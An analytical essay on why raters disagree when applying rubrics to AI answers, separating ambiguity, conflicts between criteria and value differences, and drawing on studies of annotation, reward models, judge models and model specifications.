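In their definitions, Buyl and colleagues assume an oracle that judges perfectly which answer follows a principle better. In their experiments, they used GPT-4o as the oracle. They gave it the prompt, both answers and one principle, and it could choose either answer or neither. They repeated each question with the answers in reverse order and discarded the few cases in which the order changed the result. This removes one known bias, but people might still read the principles differently from GPT-4o.

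Discretion arbitrariness depends heavily on the choice of oracle. When asked directly which answer was better, GPT-4o went against the consensus in only 0.65% of cases in hh-rlhf and 0.93% in PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 9.3% and 6.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o had supplied the verdicts that made up the consensus, so it was largely agreeing with itself. For other annotators, discretion arbitrariness partly measures how far their judgment differs from GPT-4o's. A person who understands "harm" more broadly than GPT-4o can count as arbitrary even when applying the principle faithfully.

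A pair also counts as a consensus even if only one principle favours an answer and the other twenty favour neither. An annotator who then chooses the other answer for a good reason outside the list counts as arbitrary. The annotators hadn't been given these principles. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful and harmful. The 28.9% is therefore the rate at which annotators departed from principles chosen afterwards, not the rate at which they disobeyed instructions.

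The shares of conflict and indifference also depend on the list of principles. Buyl and colleagues note that adding principles tends to reduce indifference and increase conflict. Their list contains one principle that puts the common good above individual preferences and another that puts individual liberty above collective welfare. Any pair of answers that involves this choice is likely to count as a conflict, whatever the annotators think.

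### The hermeneutic reply

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, discusses these findings using hermeneutics, the theory of how people interpret texts. Buyl and colleagues describe a verdict against a consensus among the principles as arbitrary discretion, but Razeghi would more likely describe it as "misreading or ignoring the text". On this view, the annotator has failed to apply the principles, because their agreement left nothing to choose.

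This description doesn't fit the audited datasets well, because their annotators had no text to misread or ignore. It fits a rubric better, but it covers two failures. A rater who misreads a criterion needs clearer wording or more training. A rater who understands the criterion and ignores it may be careless, or may care more about something the rubric omits.

Razeghi's main thesis also counts against the description. The paper argues that a general principle rarely settles by itself how it applies to a particular case, because someone usually has to decide which features of the case matter. If so, GPT-4o's verdict on a single principle is often an interpretation too, and when an annotator disagrees with it, the misreading could be GPT-4o's rather than the annotator's.

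Razeghi more usefully suggests that people or systems applying principles should record why one principle prevailed over another, as judges do in written opinions. These reasons would show whether an annotator read the principle differently from the oracle ("this isn't really harmful") or gave priority to another consideration ("it is harmful, but the user has a right to know").

### Is conflict only another kind of ambiguity?

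A possible objection is that criterion conflict is just another kind of ambiguity. On this view, a rubric without a priority rule is incomplete rather than inconsistent, and raters fill the gap in different ways, just as they do when a criterion doesn't define "harm". *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this view, treating contradictions between principles as one type of "specification ambiguity" and tracing an example to gaps in the specification.

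The objection depends on three premises. The first is that a rubric should yield one verdict on every answer, so it is defective if it doesn't say which criteria take priority. The second is that meeting or missing a single criterion never settles the verdict alone, so two criteria can favour different verdicts without contradicting each other. The third is that a text is ambiguous whenever competent raters can fill its gaps in different ways.

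A trade-off satisfies most of these premises. In the cancer example, the raters may agree on what both criteria mean and that the answer meets one but not the other. The developer can settle the overall verdict by adding "completeness prevails over calm", without changing what either criterion means. The rubric was incomplete, as the objection says, but calling it ambiguous, as in the last premise, stretches the word, because every criterion has a single reading.

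A rule that settles a conflict between criteria can introduce a vague threshold. If completeness always took priority, the rubric would favour even an answer that frightens the user by listing forty unlikely diseases. The developer might therefore add "unless the cause is extremely unlikely", and raters would then have to decide what counts as extremely unlikely.

The objection applies less well to contradictions. In the secrecy-law example, no definition of "inform" or "applicable law" allows an answer that meets both rules. Each rule is also a requirement, so the premise that criteria are only considerations to weigh is false here. A priority rule would determine which requirement the model breaks, but the model would still break one. To remove the contradiction, OpenAI would have to change what one rule requires, for example by exempting omissions that the law forbids the model to mention.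 The objector can call this exception a missing sentence too, but adding it would permit an answer that the old rule forbade, so it does more than clarify that rule.

Contradictions between strict criteria resemble conflicts between what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rules, and trade-offs resemble conflicts between what he called principles. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that rules are all-or-nothing. A valid rule settles any case it covers, so when two rules demand incompatible things, one must be invalid or have an exception. Principles have weight, so one can outweigh another in a particular case, and the outweighed principle is still a good reason in the next case.

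In a rubric with weighted yes-or-no criteria, a rater judges each criterion like a rule, as met or not met, and the reward formula then gives it a weight, like a principle. The weighted sum can hide a contradiction between criteria, because the answers still get scores and one still wins. The developer may notice only that no answer ever gets full marks. A fixed weight is also cruder than Dworkin's weighing, because the importance of a principle can vary from case to case. For example, completeness should probably count for more when the omitted cause is a treatable emergency than when it is a one-in-a-million disease.

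Dworkin's work also suggests that raters aren't always free to choose when a rubric has no priority rule. Hart held that judges must make new law when existing rules don't settle a case. Dworkin replied that principles still bind judges and can favour one decision over another. Similarly, the purpose of a medical rubric may make one priority clearly better than another, even if the developer never wrote that priority down. Two raters who order the criteria differently would then not be equally right. The rubric still needs a priority rule, because raters may also disagree about the rubric's purpose.

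### Finding conflicts through behaviour

Developers can search for conflicts by writing cases that force a choice. Zhang and colleagues sampled 150,000 pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write user requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a punchy paragraph, with no caveats, claiming that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The model has to choose between doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice.

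Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then scored each answer on each value from 0 (strong opposition) to 6 (strong support), and the researchers measured disagreement by the spread of these scores. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios produced wide disagreement across most of the models.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such disagreement points to faults in a specification by checking answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. The evaluators were again models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and each rated every answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two evaluators did not rate it compliant. All five OpenAI models failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, compared with 5.1% of scenarios on which they disagreed strongly. The researchers reason that if very different answers all fail,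 the specification may leave no acceptable answer. This is a sensible way to find possible contradictions, but five failures don't prove one, because a sixth answer might have complied.

The evaluators also often disagreed with each other. Over 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. On average, pairs of evaluators agreed about 72% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance. This gives a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, of 0.42.

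Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this disagreement to different interpretations of the Model Spec, but their examples suggest more than one cause. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories was not factual. This is ambiguity, because the evaluators interpreted the same requirement of factual accuracy differently. In another case, a model refused to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved, citing a principle that lets the model push back against requests that harm the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet disapproved, citing a rule that allows the model to transform text the user provides. This looks more like a conflict, because the evaluators relied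 on different provisions. The kappa of 0.42 combines both kinds of case.

Criteria can also conflict without producing disagreement. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues see a tension here between the Model Spec's principles on factual accuracy and those on presenting any point of view. A developer who looked only for disagreement would have missed this case, because the models all resolved the tension the same way.

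### Finding conflicts in the text

Xie and colleagues avoid relying on model behaviour, partly because a fault that all models handle the same way produces no disagreement, and disagreement can arise without any fault because models differ in training and ability. OpenAI also updates the Model Spec and its models on separate schedules, and outsiders don't know which version shaped which model. Their method, VeriSpec, therefore examines the specification itself.

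VeriSpec divides the Model Spec into 405 rules, each stating when it applies and what the model must then do, along with any exceptions and worked examples that affect how to read it. Two rules are inconsistent if, in some realistic situation, both apply and no response can satisfy both. The method compares only rules with the same level of authority, because the Model Spec ranks its sections in a chain of command, which already gives a priority rule for conflicts between levels.

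There are over 80,000 possible pairs of rules, so the method first groups related rules into 32 sets. Claude Opus 5 then searches each set for inconsistencies. For each one it reports, it must describe a concrete situation, explain why no response satisfies both rules, and show that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict. Five passes produced 13 candidates, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them.

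When the same model didn't have to provide this evidence, it reported 221 candidates, and the reviewers confirmed only three. In most of the others, the document already resolved the conflict through an exception, a worked example or the chain of command, or a single response could satisfy both rules. A developer who compares two criteria out of context should therefore expect many false alarms.

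Even some of the five confirmed cases are debatable. In one, a user describes putting their child at risk and asks the model to say that they are not a bad mother. One passage says the model may follow norms of politeness, and another tells it not to flatter. Since the first passage only permits politeness, a kind answer without flattery seems to break neither rule. In another case, a user asks the model to add comments to broken code and return only the code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, while another says that code should "typically" run without syntax errors. If "typically" allows exceptions, the model can leave the error alone. The secrecy law case is the clearest conflict of the five, because its two rules leave the least room for another reading. Before calling two criteria contradictory, a developer needs to check that they conflict on every reasonable reading.

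VeriSpec also misses trade-offs by design. It would not report the two criteria in the cancer example because an answer can satisfy both, even though raters may still disagree about every answer the model has written so far. If the rubric is short, a developer can check for both kinds of conflict with little effort. Ten criteria form only 45 pairs, so a person can look in each pair for a case where no answer could meet both criteria. The developer can then collect answers that meet one criterion of a pair but not the other, and check whether the rubric determines which answer should win.

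## Raters with different values: when shared wording does not bring agreement

Suppose a developer has clarified the cancer rubric, and five raters all take "alarm the user needlessly" to mean frightening the user more than the medical facts warrant. All five know that the odds of the cancer are one in ten thousand, but two still fail the answer. One of the two says that a sleepless week is a real harm and that such a small risk doesn't justify it. A rater who passed the answer replies that people are entitled to know about anything that might kill them. The raters disagree about how much fear a remote danger warrants, which a dictionary or medical textbook can't settle.

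This is a value difference, which by definition remains when raters read the rubric the same way and agree on the facts. Anyone who claims to have found one therefore needs evidence that the raters did both. Raters with different values may still give the same verdict. If the rubric says that completeness matters more than calm, all five raters may pass the answer, two of them against their own judgment.

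### Taste, expertise and strictness

A rater who likes short answers may have no opinion about how long other people's answers should be, in which case the preference is a taste. A rater with a value thinks the reward should favour some answers even for users who would choose differently. Suppose a rater fails an answer to someone whose mother has just died because it contains cheerful emojis. The objection is a matter of taste if the rater is happy for other bereaved users to get emojis when they like them, but it reflects a value if the rater thinks a chatbot should never be cheerful about a death. Many raters will never have considered which they mean.

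When raters disagree because their expertise differs, they disagree about facts. A doctor may fail a soothing answer because she knows the symptom can signal an emergency, and a layperson who learns this may change his verdict. Personal experience is harder to classify. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that it is a form of expertise, because members of an affected community may know things about a text that other raters miss. A former cancer patient who fails the answer in our example may know better than the other raters what waiting for a diagnosis is like, and she can tell them. But she may also give fear more weight because she has felt it, and hearing about her experience won't necessarily lead the others to do the same.

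Some raters are strict and use the low end of every scale. Xu and Jurgens cite research that links lenient ratings to personality traits such as agreeableness, so strictness can be a habit, but it can also follow from a rater's values. Suppose a rater thinks an answer will harm the user with probability p, and regards passing a harmful answer as k times as bad as failing a harmless one. The expected loss is pk from passing the answer and 1 − p from failing it, so the rater should fail it when p exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% for a rater with k = 1 and 10% for a rater with k = 9. If both put the risk at 30%, the first will pass the answer and the second will fail it. The second rater will look like a harsh marker on every answer, but is strict because they believe passing a harmful answer is the worse mistake.

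### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Whether disagreement between raters is a fault depends on what the developer asked them to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief that the guidelines spell out, as when a social media company needs posts sorted by its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own judgment, as in a survey. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets follow neither approach properly, so the labels reflect neither one consistently applied standard nor a proper survey of opinion.

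In an experiment designed to illustrate the contrast, 60 people randomly assigned to three groups of 20 all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition to work from.

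| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

From the two columns, chance agreement works out at about 0.67 to 0.71 in every group, so the mix of labels explains little of the gap in kappa. The control group's result suggests that telling raters to follow criteria without spelling them out achieves very little. Röttger and colleagues infer that these raters fell back on their own views, because there was no systematic difference between the posts they disagreed on and the posts the descriptive group disagreed on.

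They also take the low agreement in the descriptive group as a sign that people hold varied beliefs about what is hateful. This is plausible, but people can also understand the word "hateful" differently. For instance, they may disagree on whether it covers a post that insults one person but not a group. Detailed guidelines can settle both what the word means and which values to apply, so we can't tell how much of the rise in agreement from 0.20 to 0.78 comes from each. The prescriptive group may also have applied a standard that many of its members reject.

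The 3 to 2 split on the cancer answer means something different under each paradigm. If the rubric defines needless alarm as naming a cause with odds below one in a thousand without suggesting a next step, a split means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the developer should find out which. If the raters instead answered the question "Would this answer frighten you more than you would want?", the same votes give a rough estimate that 40% of people would mind, and coaching the raters until they agreed would destroy that information. Some of those votes may still be mistakes, but descriptive annotation doesn't specify a correct label, so it is hard to tell a careless vote from a sincere dissent.

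Most rubrics look prescriptive, but raters must use their own judgment to apply words such as "needlessly" and "appropriate". A developer who uses these words may be collecting raters' opinions without realising it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they report it with each label. In a rubric, this record would help show whether a dissenting verdict came from a written rule or from the rater's own standards.

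Raters may also struggle to apply a fixed rule without bringing in their own views. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) in which people judged either whether an outfit had certain features or whether it broke a dress code that forbids those features. People were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than that it had the forbidden features. They seem to have considered the consequences for the person wearing it.

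### The case for keeping disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that differing labels can record legitimate viewpoints and that researchers should keep them instead of merging them into one. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) distinguish two forms in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*. Weak perspectivists collect many labels for each item but may still reduce them to one, for example by a weighted vote. Strong perspectivists keep all the labels when they train and evaluate a model.

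In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, Sirotkina (2026) uses "weak perspectivism" for the view that a correct answer exists, which suits factual tasks, and "strong perspectivism" for the view that several valid answers coexist, which suits evaluative ones. Her account is narrower than the original definition by Basile and colleagues, who allow that even weak perspectivists may believe raters can differ without anyone being wrong. Her distinction is still useful for rubrics because a single rubric often contains both factual and evaluative criteria. A developer could merge the verdicts on "states the correct dose" and keep the individual verdicts on "respects the user's feelings".

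Low agreement alone doesn't show that raters have different values. Basile and colleagues, who doubt that any task is fully objective, give examples from medicine, including a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. But doctors who disagree about a slide presumably don't have different values about tumours.

Their moral argument is that using majority labels treats the largest group's opinion as the truth. Suppose one person in five objects to jokes about illness and fails every answer that contains one, while everyone else passes them. If five randomly chosen raters judge each answer, the majority label will be a failure for only about 6% of these answers. With fifteen raters, it will be a failure for about 0.4%. Adding raters makes the majority label more reliable but also hides the minority more completely. Merging therefore loses information, but that doesn't show that the minority's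 view should affect the reward, because the developer would want to lose the same votes if those raters had misread the criterion.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argued that labels vary partly because raters genuinely disagree, the task is subjective or several answers are plausible, and that this variation affects how researchers should build and test models. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that researchers first treated variation as noise to remove, then as a signal that could improve models, and should now treat it as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, because it reflects the plurality of human values. On this view, developers have a reason to preserve variation even when it doesn't make the model more accurate. Xu and colleagues want developers to recruit raters as carefully as survey researchers do and to publish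 each rater's labels. Where a system must make a single decision, they suggest recording the dissenting views, as courts do.

Their argument justifies less than they claim. They say that human label variation reflects both genuine ambiguity in the task and human subjectivity, and that it should not be eliminated. Respect for plural values is a reason to preserve disagreement about values, but not disagreement about wording. If two raters disagree because "in full" can mean two things, preserving their disagreement protects neither rater's values, and both may welcome a clearer sentence. A developer therefore has to know why raters disagree before applying the argument from pluralism.

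### Avoidable noise and unstated limits

Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that better instructions might remove much of the variation that perspectivists want to keep. They define noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, and attribute it to inattention, unclear guidelines and errors by raters or researchers. They recommend training raters with practice rounds, keeping tasks short, and running a pilot to see whether clearer instructions would resolve the disagreements. They object to keeping every label because even subjective tasks contain some noise.

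However, Kraus and Kroll don't want to remove all disagreement. They would keep it when a task draws on the rater's beliefs and experience, such as identifying sexist language, but not when the task has one right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document. They also warn against defining concepts too tightly. In their example, UCLA researchers who wanted high agreement produced a classification that put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime show *Walker Texas Ranger*. As with the rewritten rule that demanded a song, high agreement didn't mean that the raters were measuring the right thing.

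In a case study, Kraus and Kroll had to choose between two filters that would block unsuitable questions to a workplace chatbot. They asked 80 people about 50 questions that only the stricter filter had blocked. Each person rated a sample of these questions, judging whether each one called for a subjective or value-based response. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21, even though everyone had seen definitions and practised. The researchers averaged the ratings, which leaned towards "yes" for most questions, and chose the stricter filter. They had to combine the ratings somehow, because a product with one filter needs one decision. But the low alpha may also have come from the wording, since the definition of a subjective response included assertions on which reasonable people would disagree. Raters had to guess what reasonable people think, and raters with the same values could guess differently.

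Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism but think it leaves important decisions open. If disagreement is no longer a sign of poor work, researchers need another way to identify careless raters. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checking whether raters are consistent with themselves and including control items on which all reasonable people would agree. Perspectivists also rarely say how much disagreement is acceptable. Someone might reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The developer of a medical rubric has to decide whether the view that patients should never hear bad news is a legitimate perspective or a mistake.

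The developer must also decide whose perspective counts. Fleisig and colleagues would rely on people with medical training for medical knowledge, but on all members of a community for its norms. Keeping every label doesn't avoid this decision, because counting every rater equally is also a choice about whose perspective counts.

### An audit of divided preferences

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined why people disagree in two datasets used to train reward models. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose one or called a tie, and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer in about 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as significant.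 They also restored the high-disagreement samples that the original HelpSteer2 release had left out.

A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different answers, unless every rater called it a tie or had only a slight preference. About 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

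The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. The table gives the share of diverging pairs to which they assigned each cause.

| Cause | What divided the raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Answers to different valid readings of the request | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
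| Aesthetic taste | Style, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Refusals because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply or refuse | Whether to help at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse or refuse | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken content in an answer | 14% | 24% |

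The columns add up to 161% and 162% because a pair could have several causes. Three of the researchers coded 50 further pairs from each dataset to measure their agreement. Kappa for the complete set of causes was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is moderate agreement, similar to that between the legal and financial experts who graded answers for *PRBench*.

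Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. The audit gives good reason to doubt that the disagreement is all noise, but their conclusion is too strong. The list has no category for a rater who clicked the wrong button or had no settled preference. Researchers who look for a sensible reason behind a split will usually find one, because almost any two answers differ in length or layout. The coders agreed because they found similar reasons, but their agreement doesn't show that the raters had those reasons in mind.

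Xu and colleagues read the audit as showing that fewer than a quarter of the divided cases were pure annotation error. But the "errors" category covers errors in the answers. A rater may overlook a false claim by mistake, or notice it and forgive it, perhaps because of different priorities. The category combines both, so its share doesn't measure how often raters made mistakes.

#### Are length and format values?

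Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer covers the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on the person. Zhang and colleagues classify verbosity and format as response style, where personal taste matters more than content. Xu and colleagues count differences in how raters weigh conciseness or tone as part of the diversity of human values.

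A third possibility is that nobody had told the raters how long a good answer should be or who would read it. A rater who imagines a shopper in a hurry will prefer the short answer, while one who imagines an anxious gift-giver may prefer the long one. These raters differ in what they assume about the user, not in what they value. The same is true of many disputes about complexity, where the prompt doesn't show whether the user is a beginner or an expert. A criterion such as "answer in under 100 words unless the user asks for detail" would probably settle many disputes about length, and few raters would object to it on principle.

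A preference about length can still reflect a value. A rater may believe that a model should give people everything they need to decide for themselves, even when those people would rather have a quick recommendation. That rater would think the 100-word rule is wrong, not just inconvenient. The labels don't distinguish this rater from one who simply likes longer responses.

The categories that most clearly involve values are safety, whether to comply or refuse, and how to refuse. Together they cover at most 41% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2, even assuming no pair falls into more than one category. Part of this gap probably comes from the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from a dataset about harmful requests. The number of value differences an audit finds therefore depends partly on the prompts it covers.

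#### What reward models and judges do with divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models assign smaller reward gaps to answers that divide people. They trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on merged labels and some on every rater's label, and evaluated them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The reward gaps were almost as large on divided pairs as on agreed ones. For example, a model trained to predict merged HelpSteer2 scores had an average gap of 1.57 on pairs where raters agreed, 1.22 on diverging pairs, and 1.34 on pairs where each answer had a rater who significantly preferred it. The gap was only 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie, so the model was better at distinguishing ties from preferences than disputed pairs from agreed ones.

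They also tested whether a small reward gap could identify divided pairs. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair ranks as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Standard reward models, including two large existing ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's label didn't help.

Their alternative gives each answer a distribution of rewards instead of one number. The model treats a difference in reward of up to 0.5 in either direction as a tie and a difference of more than 1.5 as a significant preference. Suppose two pairs of answers both have an average difference of zero, so the average alone can't distinguish them. For a pair whose difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call a tie. For a pair with a standard deviation of 2, it predicts only 20% ties,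 with about 23% of raters significantly preferring each answer.

This method raised AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and its models predicted which answer people preferred about as well as standard models did. A related method, which predicts the distribution of scores from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These improvements are modest, and the predicted spread doesn't show why people disagree, so a developer couldn't use it to choose between rewording a criterion and consulting more people.

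Judge models have a similar problem. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed, compared with 73.1% of those on which they agreed. When people were divided over an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. In effect, it applied an unwritten rule that favours compliance over caution, although the human raters had not settled the question. A model deliberately trained to refuse any request that someone might consider unsafe would lose points for doing so.

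### Agreement within and across groups

If people's values depend partly on their background, raters who share a background should agree with each other more than they agree with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) measure this in *GRASP*. For each demographic group, they calculate Krippendorff's alpha among its members and a similar chance-corrected measure of agreement between members and everyone else. The group association index is the first divided by the second. An index above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders, and below 1 means the reverse. The index includes agreement with outsiders because high agreement within a group might only mean that the task was easy.

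They applied the measure to DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each of 104 US raters judged every conversation for 16 kinds of safety problem. The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater if that rater marked at least one problem. To see which results could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculated the figures.

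| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender made no significant difference on their own, but several combinations of race and gender did. After a correction for the number of tests, only the index for White men, a group of nine people, remained significant.

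Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the agreement among White men to their strong tendency to choose "safe" over "unsafe", by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. This tendency could simply be leniency. Alpha corrects for a general lean towards one label, so leniency alone wouldn't produce high agreement, but lenient raters may flag only flagrant cases, which are easier to agree on. White men in the sample may also have had a narrower idea of harm, or cared less about some harms. The combined verdict doesn't show which of the 16 problems a rater marked, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Prabhakaran and colleagues leave the causes open.

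Sirotkina's more recent study had many more raters, but they judged political images rather than AI answers. It used about 82,000 ratings from 5,575 US adults to train a model that predicts which groups will view an image more favourably. The groups that disagreed varied from image to image, so a photograph might divide people by party but not by gender. A developer who compared only the groups' average verdicts could miss such differences.

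Strong disagreement between groups doesn't prove that they have different values, because they may read the same words differently. Fleisig and colleagues cite a study of Venezuelan workers who made apparent errors when labelling images because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. Their labels would have looked like evidence of a distinctive group perspective, although a better translation might have removed the difference. Xu and Jurgens note that people with different identities may systematically interpret an ambiguous text differently. Groups may also know different facts, as when members of a community recognise a threat that outsiders take for a joke.

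A lack of group differences doesn't rule out value differences either. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that people's moral values influence their judgments of offensiveness more than their region or culture does, and warn against inferring an individual's judgment from group membership. For example, two neighbours of the same age, race and party can disagree about whether to tell a frightened patient about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of cancer.

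## What a split vote shows and what votes on single criteria add

Suppose three panels of five raters separately judge the cancer answer, using the rubric with two criteria and no rule for combining them. Each panel passes the answer by 3 votes to 2. All the raters agree that it gives the possible causes in full, but the panels split for different reasons.

In panel A, the raters read "needlessly" in two ways. Three take it to mean "without a medical reason" and pass the answer, because the cancer is a real possibility. Two take it to mean "more than is needed to convey the information" and fail the answer, because it could have been gentler. All five have the same values and would accept either definition if the developer wrote it down.

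In panel B, all five raters think the answer alarms the user needlessly. Three pass it anyway because they value completeness more than keeping the user calm, and two fail it because they have the opposite priority.

In panel C, all five raters take "needlessly" to mean "more than the information is worth to the user", and they agree that the chance of cancer is one in ten thousand. Three think knowing about that chance is worth a sleepless week, and two think it isn't. In panels A and C, all the raters also think an answer fails overall if it fails any one criterion.

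| Votes (pass to fail) | Panel A: two readings | Panel B: no priority rule | Panel C: different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 |
| "Gives the possible causes in full" | 5 to 0 | 5 to 0 | 5 to 0 |
| "Does not alarm the user needlessly" | 3 to 2 | 0 to 5 | 3 to 2 |

Any measure computed from the overall vote, such as pairwise disagreement or entropy, is the same for all three panels. The votes on the second criterion distinguish panel B from the other two. Its members agree on both criteria, so they must disagree about how to get from the criteria to a verdict, which a new definition of "needlessly" would not change. Panels A and C have identical votes in every row, even though defining the word would end the disagreement in panel A and the members of panel C already share a definition.

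### Keeping each rater's votes together

A developer also needs to know how each rater voted. Suppose another panel has the same totals as panel A, but the two raters who found the answer needlessly alarming passed it, and two of the three who didn't find it alarming failed it. The word "needlessly" can't explain why those two failed it. They may have objected to something the rubric doesn't mention, such as the answer's length.

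One way to check is to count how many pairs of raters who disagree overall gave the same verdict on every criterion. Each panel in the table has six pairs who disagree overall. In panels A and C, none of the six gave the same verdict on every criterion, because the two raters who failed the answer are also the two who marked it as needlessly alarming. In panel B, all six did. A high share of such pairs means the raters split after judging the criteria. They may rank the criteria differently, use a criterion of their own, or choose arbitrarily.

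A low share is harder to interpret, because raters may adjust their criterion verdicts to fit a conclusion they have already reached. A member of panel B who wants to pass the answer might mark it as not needlessly alarming, to avoid seeming inconsistent. If two others did the same, panel B's votes would look the same as panel A's. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite research that recommends judging criteria separately for a similar reason, the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences the scores for particular features. Asking for the criterion verdicts first would reduce the problem. Having different people give the overall verdict would also reduce it, but would make it impossible to match each person's overall vote with their criterion votes.

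The comparison also depends on the raters in panels A and C rejecting any answer they think fails a criterion. If all five members of panel A put completeness first, they would pass the answer 5 to 0 and still split 3 to 2 on "needlessly". The developer would then see the ambiguity only in the criterion votes. The ambiguity might not affect the overall verdict until the model wrote two equally complete answers that differed in how alarming they were.

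Panels A and C still need to be distinguished. Both panels split on the second criterion, but a split vote alone doesn't show that a criterion is ambiguous. Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language, makes the same point about disagreements over statutes and contracts in *Ambiguity in Law*. The usual legal test is whether a text has more than one reasonable interpretation. Panel C's members all interpret the criterion the same way, so their split is no evidence of a second interpretation. The DELTA score of Dong and colleagues, which counts both kinds of disagreement, would be the same for both panels.

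The raters may not know which kind of panel they are in. *Generative Interpretation* (2023) describes an experiment in which laypeople and judges interpreted contracts and then estimated how many other participants would agree with them. Both groups overestimated how common their own interpretation was. A member of panel A who makes the same mistake won't suspect that the others read "needlessly" differently, and may conclude that they were careless or don't mind frightening patients. Asking raters why others disagreed with them is therefore unlikely to help. It is more promising to ask each rater what the word means, and better still to change the definition and see whether the votes change.

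### How the rubric and the raters act together

Ambiguity and criterion conflict are properties of a rubric and a case, while a value difference is a property of the raters. This distinction is analytical, not a finding of any study, but it explains why real disagreements are often hard to classify. Whoever does the rating, "needlessly" has two readings and the rubric has no priority rule for an answer that is complete but alarming. A value difference between raters exists even if nobody asks them to rate anything.

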